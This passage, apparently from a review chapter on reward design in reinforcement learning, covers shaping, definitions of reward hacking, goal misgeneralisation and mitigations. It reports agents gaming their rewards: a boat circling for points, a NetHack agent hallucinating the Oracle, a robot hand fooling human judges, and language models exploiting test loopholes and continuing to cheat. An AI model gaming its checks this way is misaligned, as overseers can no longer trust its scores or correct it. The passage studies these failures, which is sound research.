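Self-play probably reconciles this result with the argument that one reward at the end of a long game teaches an agent almost nothing. When an agent plays an equally unskilled copy of itself, one side still wins, so even a beginner regularly experiences both outcomes. A beginner in Pokémon Red never beats the Champion, so it never receives the final reward.

The shaped reward wasn't a perfect guide to winning, even for a very strong agent. While investigating a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. The researchers think training hadn't produced this improvement because the change left the shaped reward about the same.

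### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

The win-only agent trained on exactly what the designers wanted and learned much more slowly. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto give a general argument for why this can happen. They hold that a limited agent may do better by the designer's own measure when it trains on some other reward. The argument has five steps:

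1. The designer's measure and the agent's reward are separate things. The measure scores a whole run of behavior, for example 1 if the Champion loses and 0 otherwise, while the reward is what the agent learns from.
2. A designer can judge any reward by its results. This means training the agent on it, scoring the behavior with the designer's measure, and averaging over the environments the agent is likely to face.
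3. The measure can itself serve as the reward, so it is one of the candidates. The best candidate is therefore at least as good as the measure.
4. If an agent always found the best policy for whatever reward it had, no other candidate could beat the measure.
5. Real agents have limited training, memory and foresight. For them, another candidate may produce a higher score.

The first four steps are close to true by definition. The fifth shows only that a better reward is possible, so whether one exists has to be checked case by case.

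Overstating a goal's value during training can lead an agent to a better result. Suppose an agent's discount factor is fixed at 0.9. It can take a prize worth 1 on the next step, which ends the episode, or walk to a goal worth 10 that it reaches on the 30th step. The designer doesn't care about the delay and wants the 10. But the goal's discounted value is only 10 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.47, so the agent takes the prize. If the designer overstates the goal's value as 30, its discounted value rises to 1.41, and the agent walks to the goal, which is ten times better by the designer's measure. Potential-based shaping couldn't have achieved this, because it would have preserved the agent's preference for the prize.

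The better reward is only better for that particular agent, with those environments and that amount of training. Suppose the designer later raises the discount factor to 0.999, and the agent meets a version of the task where the walk succeeds only 5% of the time. The walk is then worth 0.5 on average by the designer's measure, so the agent should take the prize. But the reward was overstated to compensate for the agent's short horizon. With the longer horizon, it makes the walk worth about 1.46, so the agent attempts the walk instead.

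Finding a better reward also requires a measure that the designer trusts and can compute, and testing each candidate takes at least one full training run.

### How people tune rewards

In practice, designers choose rewards informally. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on training agents to drive. The researchers behind eight of the publications described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Only one of the ten papers examined most closely gave a thorough account of its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Without all of these, a reader can't work out what the weights mean.

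OpenAI Five is a partial exception, since its designers set the rewards once, from their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. After noticing that all five heroes tended to stay together, they added a penalty for heroes who left their assigned part of the map. The penalty made little difference when they tested it.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts typically considered one situation and action at a time and asked how good that action was compared with others. But an agent maximises the *sum* of its rewards, so sensible judgments about single steps can together specify the wrong task.

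In the five-square corridor, for example, a step forward is good, a step back is neutral and reaching the exit is best when each is judged separately. But rewards based on those judgments made pacing back and forth worth more than walking out.

The experts also overfitted their rewards, tuning them too closely to one learning set-up. In separate computational experiments, Booth and colleagues confirmed that a reward function can be overfitted to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. In the corridor, for example, a final reward of 10 stops the pacing at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.997. A designer who tried only 0.9 would not notice the problem.

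Singh, Lewis and Barto argue that the best reward depends on the agent. If so, a designer who tunes a reward by watching one agent will tend to overfit it to that agent. This does no harm if researchers use the reward only for that agent, but it becomes a problem when they publish it as a description of the task or use it to compare algorithms.

Designers can detect some of these mistakes before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between different patterns of behavior. In the corridor, a person would prefer walking out to pacing, but the reward function with the flat bonus ranks pacing higher. The paper warns that the measure can mislead a designer if people don't report their preferences accurately. Detecting the mistake in the corridor also depends on someone thinking to ask about pacing.

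### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now carry out this trial and error. In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which asks a language model to write reward functions as short programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes how it works:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code. It writes several reward functions without seeing any reward that comes with the simulator.
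2. A separate policy trains on each one.
3. The program scores each policy on the task and keeps the reward function that produced the best one.
4. The language model sees how each term of that reward changed during training, writes revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

In one run, the language model wrote eight reward functions for making a robot arm press a button, and a separate policy trained on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded, although the same model had written both rewards from the same description.

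This resembles the search that Singh, Lewis and Barto describe, since a reward counts as good if it leads to good results by a separate measure. It probably also has the same risk of overfitting, because the program selects rewards that work well with one algorithm and one length of training.

Later systems changed parts of the cycle. Before training with a new reward function, CARD (2025) checks whether the function ranks earlier successes above earlier failures. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of reward functions and uses people's preferences to choose among them. RDA (2026) replaces the task score with a model that uses images of the behavior to rate how much of the task the robot completed.

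The 2026 study compared six such systems with equal amounts of policy training on four sets of simulated robot tasks. REvolve did best on three sets, and RDA beat it on the fourth. There was no clear ranking among the other four systems. Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

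The study also tested 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by how often the policy succeeded at the task
- letting the language model see its previous four turns

Two systems made by adding a few simple changes to RDA ranked first and second overall. One of them had no access to the task score. The researchers had tuned it on only four tasks, but the ranking held when they left those tasks out.

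Based on task scores, the study claims that language models typically write far better rewards than people do. Two of the researchers checked how meaningful these scores were by watching videos of the trained policies. None of the systems consistently completed the harder tasks in a natural way. In two of these tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available score, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

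In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The study was very small, with only two raters, both of whom were involved in the research. Even so, a policy that scores well at walking while hopping backwards is enough to show that the score is faulty.

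Replacing the score with a judge that watches the robot may not solve the problem. The raters' judgments of whether a policy had completed its task correlated strongly with the score on simple arm movements (0.78) but only weakly on the assistive (0.36) and humanoid (0.26) tasks. Force and speed are hard to see in a video, so the researchers expect models that judge from images to have the same difficulty, and recommend giving them the relevant measurements as well.

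## How agents collect intermediate rewards without finishing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

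OpenAI had included the game in a set of tests for racing agents, assuming that a high score meant a good race. This agent earned an excellent score without finishing the race.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw remarks that people know reward hacking when they see it but have trouble defining it. Exact definitions compare the *proxy reward*, the function the agent trains on, with the *true reward*, a function that fully captures the intended objective.

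Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether the two can ever disagree about which of two policies is better. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A switch from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

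The five-square corridor shows how strict this is. The proxy reward is 1 for each step forward plus the exit reward, the true reward is the exit reward alone, and γ is 0.9.

| Behaviour | Proxy return, exit worth 2 | True return | Proxy return, exit worth 10 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 4.90 | 1.46 | 10.73 | 7.29 |
| Walk to square 3 and pace | 6.16 | 0 | 6.16 | 0 |
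| Pace between squares 0 and 1 | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Walk out in one episode out of four, otherwise stay on square 0 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 2.68 | 1.82 |

With an exit reward of 2, pacing scores higher than walking out under the proxy, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. Raising the exit reward to 10 makes walking out the best policy under both reward functions, but the pair is still hackable. An agent that always paces scores higher under the proxy than one that occasionally finishes (5.26 versus 2.68), but scores lower under the true reward.

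The trick in the last row of the table works very generally. An agent can mix the best and worst policies to get any return between theirs. If the two reward functions place a third policy at different points on that scale, a mixture between those points ranks above it under one function and below it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same return. Limiting the comparison to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid this result. They caution that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never pass through the policies that the two functions rank differently.

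Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a *reference policy*, which stands for the behavior the designer had in mind when writing the reward. Their definition has two parts:

1. The proxy has to be reasonable, meaning that proxy and true reward correlate positively over the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

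Suppose the reference policy in the corridor walks straight out, and the proxy adds 1 to the true reward on each of the policy's four steps. With an exit reward of 2, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.85 (treating the time after the exit as steps without reward), so the flat bonus counts as a reasonable proxy. But the best policy under that proxy paces near the exit and has a true return of 0, compared with 1.46 for the reference policy, so this is reward hacking. With an exit reward of 10, the best policy under the proxy walks out, so the proxy isn't hackable.

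This second definition matches ordinary usage better, but it depends on the choice of reference policy, which can be a serious problem in a long game. If the true reward is 1 for defeating the Champion and the reference policy never does so, its true reward is zero at every step. No policy can then do worse than the reference, and the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of the true reward. The designer needs a reference policy that sometimes finishes, or has to measure the true reward by an earlier milestone, such as gym badges.

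### Why an agent stops short

An agent that keeps collecting intermediate rewards and never finishes may do so for three different reasons.

The first is a repeatable reward that gives the agent a net gain each time it completes a cycle of actions. Examples are the boat's targets, the circling bicycle and Bulbasaur's healing.

The second is an intermediate reward high enough to make a detour worthwhile. Examples are an optional milestone that earns the agent more than it loses through the delay, and the reward of 0.01 per step that outweighed a distant final reward of 50.

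The third cause is unfinished training. The reward function may favor finishing, but the agent hasn't learned to do it. Whidden's Pokémon agent avoided Pokémon Centers even though it could have healed there without losing any reward.

A designer can check whether the training is unfinished or the reward function is at fault by scoring a recording of successful play with the training reward and discount factor. If the recording has a higher return than the agent's own play, the agent has more to learn. If the agent's return is higher, the reward function is at fault, and better training will probably reinforce the agent's current behaviour. In CoastRunners, the reward was at fault because circling scored higher than any normal completion of the course could.

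Potential-based shaping removes cycles that keep earning reward and detours that earn too much, if the *added* reward causes them. It doesn't remove the third cause or correct a fault in the original reward.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But the agent had no separate reward for finishing, so if OpenAI had only converted the points into potentials, every policy would have had the same return. The repair also requires a reward for finishing the race.

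In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested reward shaping with a faulty original reward. A simulated robot on a 5 × 5 grid had to carry four patches of dirt to a bin. Its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that didn't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much as picking it up. Osei added potential-based shaping that drew the robot towards the nearest dirt or, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 episodes, the robot covered two patches and delivered none. The shaping had helped it learn but had not corrected the fault in the original reward.

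*Reward Shaping* (2026), a hobbyist's account of training an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2, illustrates two of the three causes. The project is self-reported and has no controlled comparisons, so it is an example rather than strong evidence. The first version gave 1 for winning a fight and −1 for losing, which is a correct reward, but the agent still played almost randomly after thousands of episodes. The second version penalized lost health and rewarded killing enemies. The agent then won 40–50% of its fights, but fights that should take five or six turns lasted more than 40. Enemies attack when the player ends a turn, so the agent played useless cards to delay ending its turn.

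In the second version, the agent stalled even though no cycle of actions earned it a reward. The designer had penalized damage but not time, and the list of rewards for that version doesn't include one for winning. The third version added a penalty of 0.01 per turn and a reward of 1 to 2 for winning, depending on the health left. Fights shortened to between four and eight turns, and the win rate rose to 70–85%. The designer made both changes at once, so we can't tell which one stopped the stalling.

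### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

An intermediate reward can also lead an agent to a flaw in the final reward that it would otherwise never have found. This happened in NetHack, a game where the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of the short messages the game displays, such as "The door opens", and choose the one that suggested better play. They trained a network on these preferences to score each message. The agent's reward for a message was its score divided by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in the episode, with low scores set to zero.

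An agent trained on the message reward alone fought monsters, gained experience and survived for a long time. It also got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself.

In the hardest task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. It received a reward of 50 for reaching her and nothing before that. An agent trained on this reward alone made no progress. When Klissarov and colleagues added the message reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, which nobody had managed without human demonstrations.

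But the agent hardly ever left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat it, which makes the character see monsters in false shapes.
3. Stand near another monster without attacking it, and survive until that monster happened to look like the Oracle.

The program checked only whether a character that looked like the Oracle was nearby, so it recorded a success.

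Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because each reward led to acceptable behavior by itself and the combination didn't. The Oracle reward was faulty from the start, but an agent trained on it alone was too weak to exploit the fault. With the message reward added, the agent learned to stay alive long enough to do so. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have prevented this, because the hallucination earned the full 50 under the original reward.

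Two further experiments support this reading. When the program accepted only successes without hallucination, the agent still learned the task, though it succeeded less often. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without substantially changing their meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, even though the Oracle reward still contained the fault. A designer could hardly have predicted this change in behavior from the wording alone.

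*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 26 surprising results from machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. Such collections show that these failures happen in many kinds of system, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people write down the surprising cases and not the ordinary ones.

### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

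In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine faulty proxy rewards they had written for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

With five of the nine proxies, larger networks got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one of the traffic tasks, a car joins a motorway from a side road. The true reward depends on average journey time, and the proxy depends on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disturbance to the other traffic. Larger ones stopped the car on the side road for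 good, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

Increasing capability in ways other than size could also lower the true reward. In the traffic task, more precise control over acceleration lowered it while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward. More accurate information about infections had a similar but slight effect in the pandemic task.

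Whether a flawed proxy does harm seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Four of the nine proxies included the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of them did harm. Nine hand-picked examples are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a designer should check what a reward measures before tuning its weight.

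In most cases, proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation, even for agents that exploited the proxy. A designer can therefore see the two rise together in ordinary play and still end up with an agent that exploits the proxy.

These tasks weren't long games with milestones, and a larger network isn't always a more capable agent. One Riverraid proxy, which rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, worked well because better agents flew further and scored more points on the way. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

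Results from newer tests on language-model agents are more mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a set of visible tests and then scores their programs on held-out ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the held-out ones. The gap between the two scores never disappeared, but it was smaller for more capable models, which is the opposite of the trend that Pan and colleagues found.

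The two results may be compatible. An agent takes a shortcut when the shortcut is easier for it than the task. In the traffic simulation, stopping the car scored higher on the proxy than any honest solution, so a stronger agent had more reason to do it. In *SpecBench*, a good program passes both sets of tests, and a stronger model is more likely to be able to write one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested five language models in text games with planted loopholes, and most used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. Telling the models to respect the rules reduced this but didn't end it. Models that could remember earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

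How often a model exploits the scoring depends on its training as well as its ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, exploited the scoring substantially more often. This is only one pair, but comparing related models holds more constant than ranking unrelated ones.

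### Noticing that something is wrong

The simplest safeguard is to measure the final goal separately from the training reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to log such measures. In CoastRunners, a count of finished races would have exposed the problem immediately.

The separate measure has to use a different test from the one that gives the reward. Counting successes in the Oracle task with the reward program would have given 30%, because a hallucination could fool that program. A log of the deepest level reached would have revealed the trick. Similarly, the stalling card player's win rate looked plausible for a while, and the designer first noticed the problem in a graph of fight lengths.

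A person watching the agent can notice faults that don't appear in any log, but an agent trained on people's judgments can learn to fool them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as if it had succeeded.

When the true goal is impractical to measure regularly, a program can compare the agent with a policy that people have already checked. Pan and colleagues tried this on five sets of 10 to 23 policies, which one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic. Three detectors measured how differently each policy and the trusted one would act in the same situations. Random guessing would rank a problematic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 50% of the time. The best detector for each set did so 71% to 89% of the time, but every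 detector fell below 60% on at least one set, and a designer wouldn't know beforehand which one to use.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. Their countermeasures reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% under controlled conditions. The researchers expect a smaller reduction in practice, because detectors raise false alarms and agents adapt to the detectors.

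### One-off payments and penalties

Giving each reward only once prevents an agent from collecting it in a loop. If each CoastRunners target gave points only once per race, the boat couldn't keep scoring by staying in the lagoon. The Pokémon Red agents of Pleines and colleagues got stuck on healing, which could be rewarded repeatedly, but not on tiles or events, which were rewarded only once.

This doesn't help when a detour earns too much reward or when the agent can trigger the reward with a trick. The hallucinating agent, for example, needed to fool the program only once per episode.

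A penalty works if the designer already knows the exploit. In Osei's cleaning task, covering dirt raises the sensor reward by 1, so a penalty of 2 turns a gain into a loss. The robot also paid this penalty if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Every patch that stops looking dirty has ended up covered, in the robot's hands or in the bin, so

sensor reward gained = patches delivered + number of penalised events

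The designer can therefore work out how much of the sensor reward reflects actual deliveries without measuring them. If the program also stopped the robot after K penalised events, the sensor reward could exceed deliveries by at most K.

With the penalty, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. It was still holding a third when time ran out. Osei also gave this robot 300 more episodes of training and filled half of each training batch with examples of honest cleaning, so the improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone. The experiment also used only one layout. The neat equation was possible because Osei built the task and knew every way to cheat in it, but nobody knows every way to cheat in Pokémon Red.

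Penalties can also create new exploits. In the final version of the card-game rewards, the agent receives a penalty of 2 for losing all its health and another 1 for losing the fight. Winning with half its health left gives it a reward of 0.5 after the damage penalty. If the penalty per turn were more than 0.5 instead of 0.01, the agent would get a higher total reward, ignoring discounting, by losing in one turn than by winning this way in eight. PokeRL's training collapsed for a similar reason when its designers made the penalties ten times larger.

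### Staying near a trusted policy

Exploits usually take an agent into situations that the designer never considered. Human drivers, for example, almost never stop for good on a side road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Both gains are improvements over the reference policy in average discounted reward per step, in units of that reward's standard deviation. The last term, χ², measures how far the agent has moved away. It is 0 if the agent spends its time exactly as the reference policy does. It is 1 if the agent spends all its time in situations that take up half of the reference policy's time, in the same proportions, and 4 if those situations take up only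 a fifth.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. With χ² at 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With χ² at 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent may have become worse. The same proxy gain is therefore weaker evidence of progress when the agent has moved further from familiar situations.

A common alternative, used in training chatbots, is to keep the agent's *action probabilities* close to those of the reference policy. In long tasks, small differences in these probabilities add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving a cave, and the trained policy has a 0.1% chance. The two behave almost identically at any one step. After 1,000 steps, the reference policy is still in the cave in about one in 23,000 attempts, while the trained policy is still there in 37% of attempts.

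Laidlaw and colleagues compared both methods on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy has a fault similar to the Oracle task's, since it also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher (closer to zero if negative) is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Similar actions | Similar situations | Trained on true reward |
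|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone gave very poor results in every task. Keeping the agent in familiar situations beat the reference policy every time, achieving about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task but only about 11% in the pandemic task. Keeping the agent's actions similar to the reference policy's didn't help in either of those two tasks.

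These figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength, and picking that strength requires the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to use the value from the formula or guess, and might do worse.

For a long game, the greater difficulty is that this method discourages exploration. The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that the reference policy has no chance of doing. If the reference policy never gets through Mt. Moon, χ² becomes infinite as soon as the agent reaches Cerulean City, so the penalty is largest for the progress the designer wants. The method therefore suits games for which a policy that sometimes finishes already exists, perhaps one trained on recordings of human players.

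## What a trained agent goes on to pursue

An agent that finishes the game in training may still do the wrong thing in a changed version of it, even if its reward function was correct. This can happen because the agent's goal, meaning the goal that best describes what it does in new situations, can differ from anything in the reward function. The designer writes the reward function and can watch the behavior that training reinforced, but nobody writes the goal, so an observer has to infer it from what the agent does.

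### Why a correct reward function is not enough

Suppose only the exit gives a reward in the five-square corridor, and every training episode starts on square 0 with the exit on square 4. One policy walks to the exit, wherever it is, and another always walks right. Both get a return of 1.46, the highest possible, so the rewards don't favor either policy.

If the exit is moved to square 0 and the agent starts on square 2, the first policy reaches the exit in two steps and gets a return of 1.8. The second walks to the right-hand wall, keeps pushing against it and gets a return of 0. The reward function ranks the two policies correctly in this corridor, but the agent never trained in it. Policy invariance doesn't help, because it only preserves the set of optimal policies, and both policies are optimal in the training corridor.

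*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. In a *capability failure*, the agent stops acting competently. Both differ from reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the reward function it trained on.

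To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent is heading for a particular square, or it follows a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. They tested the method on paths they had constructed of each kind. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led straight to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for one that was mostly random wandering. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so people still have to judge agents in real games by watching them.

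That judgment is sometimes debatable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralisation in which the policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, and the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for it. When the goal or the obstacles moved, however, the agent got stuck, which looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralisation. Training on random positions fixed the problem.

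### The worry about milestones

Applied to shaped rewards, the worry has four steps:

1. In a long game, the agent earns milestone rewards far more often than the final-goal reward.
2. Training strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward.
3. During training, reaching milestones and getting closer to the final goal nearly always go together.
4. So where the two come apart, the agent may go after the milestones.

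Designers usually add exploration and milestone rewards to long games because agents rarely reach the final goal, so agents often get little or no reward for that goal during training. The Pokémon Red agents of Pleines and colleagues had no final-goal reward, and DreamerV3 rarely found a diamond in Minecraft even at the end of training. OpenAI Five is an exception, since every game it played ended in a win or a loss.

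Step 2 is only roughly true. PPO strengthens actions that turn out better than expected, so a reward the agent already predicts changes the policy little. Thousands of tile rewards per episode therefore don't keep pushing the policy in the same direction. A milestone reward has most of its effect while the agent is still learning to reach the milestone.

Whether a trained agent appears to pursue milestones depends on which features of the screen its network has learned to rely on, since training doesn't give the agent a goal directly.

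### CoinRun and the mazes

Step 3 matters most, and experiments by Langosco and colleagues are directly relevant to it. The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels per task, then changed one feature of the levels. None of the tasks used shaping rewards.

| Task | What earned reward | Always true in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | The coin was at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
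| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The cheese was in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reaching the line | The line was yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | There were twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Gathered keys it had no use for |

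In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In the changed levels, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some influence on its behaviour.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. A few examples far from the usual place may therefore help more than many close to it, although the two experiments used different games.

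The CoinRun agent learned something more complicated than "run to the end". Its policy learned to go right, while its *critic*, the part of a PPO agent that estimates the return, assigned the highest value to being at the end wall. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers then made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases.

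An agent may not have a single goal for an observer to identify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs of strict limits on what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from behavior alone, and examines a language model's internal representations instead.

For an agent trained in the maze with the yellow line, neither the red line nor the gem is obviously the wrong choice. Color and shape always came together in training, so the reward function did not distinguish between them. The percentage comes from 102 trials, excluding those where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

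### How rare can the telling cases be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when near-perfect training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal. In the paper, a level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still score badly on the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on every level then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only gets within 0.02 of the best possible return may produce such an agent.

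Suppose that after training, 90% of levels are distinguishing and the agent can lose more than 0.8 in each. Its average return can then fall short by more than 0.72. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, so it can be consistent with CoinRun, where making 2% of training levels distinguishing helped a great deal.

One proposed remedy is to change which levels the agent trains on. *Regret* is the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return on that level. A program that keeps choosing levels with high regret will find the ones where the agent ignores the true goal, and the agent then trains on those. In grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, though some agents still misgeneralised.

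The method needs a supply of varied levels and a reward function that is correct in all of them. Pokémon Red has one map and one story, and nobody knows the best possible return from a given point. A designer could vary the starting positions, or shuffle where items and people are. But if the reward function gives a reward for each milestone whether or not it is useful, the search for high regret will select levels where the agent collects too few milestones.

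### Keys and chests

Of these experiments, keys and chests is the most like a game with milestones. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening chests gives a reward, so the keys are unrewarded milestones.

Gathering keys as fast as possible is a good strategy when there are twice as many chests as keys, because every key is useful and there is always another chest to open. When there were twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to gather them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

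Langosco and colleagues don't report how often the agent gathered surplus keys, only that its return was much lower than in training. They suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys more easily because it meets them more often than it gets rewards for chests. If that is right, an agent can come to pursue a milestone without any milestone reward, so step 1 of the argument isn't necessary and leaving out shaping rewards wouldn't remove the problem.

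If keys did give a reward, an agent in a maze with ten keys and five chests might delay opening the last chest by 100 steps to pick up the five surplus keys, one every 20 steps. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, so this delay would reduce the discounted value of that chest's reward by about 10%.

| Reward for picking up a key | Effect of the detour on the return | If the agent takes the detour |
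|---|---|---|
| None | Lowers it slightly | Goal misgeneralisation |
| One-off bonus worth 3% of a chest | Raises it slightly | The reward function is at fault |
| Potential-based | Lowers it slightly | Goal misgeneralisation |

Further training in these mazes would reinforce the detour under the flat bonus and tend to discourage it under the potential-based reward. But an agent that trains only in mazes where every key is useful never experiences this difference. The experiments didn't test whether a flat or a potential-based reward makes an agent more likely to chase keys later.

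### When the milestone is in the reward function

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from that specification. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm the first fault can do by itself and names reward shaping as one source of that fault.

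The example has three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through a milestone with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of M. It then returns to the ordinary state and waits again. If the wait averages 100 steps and M is 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

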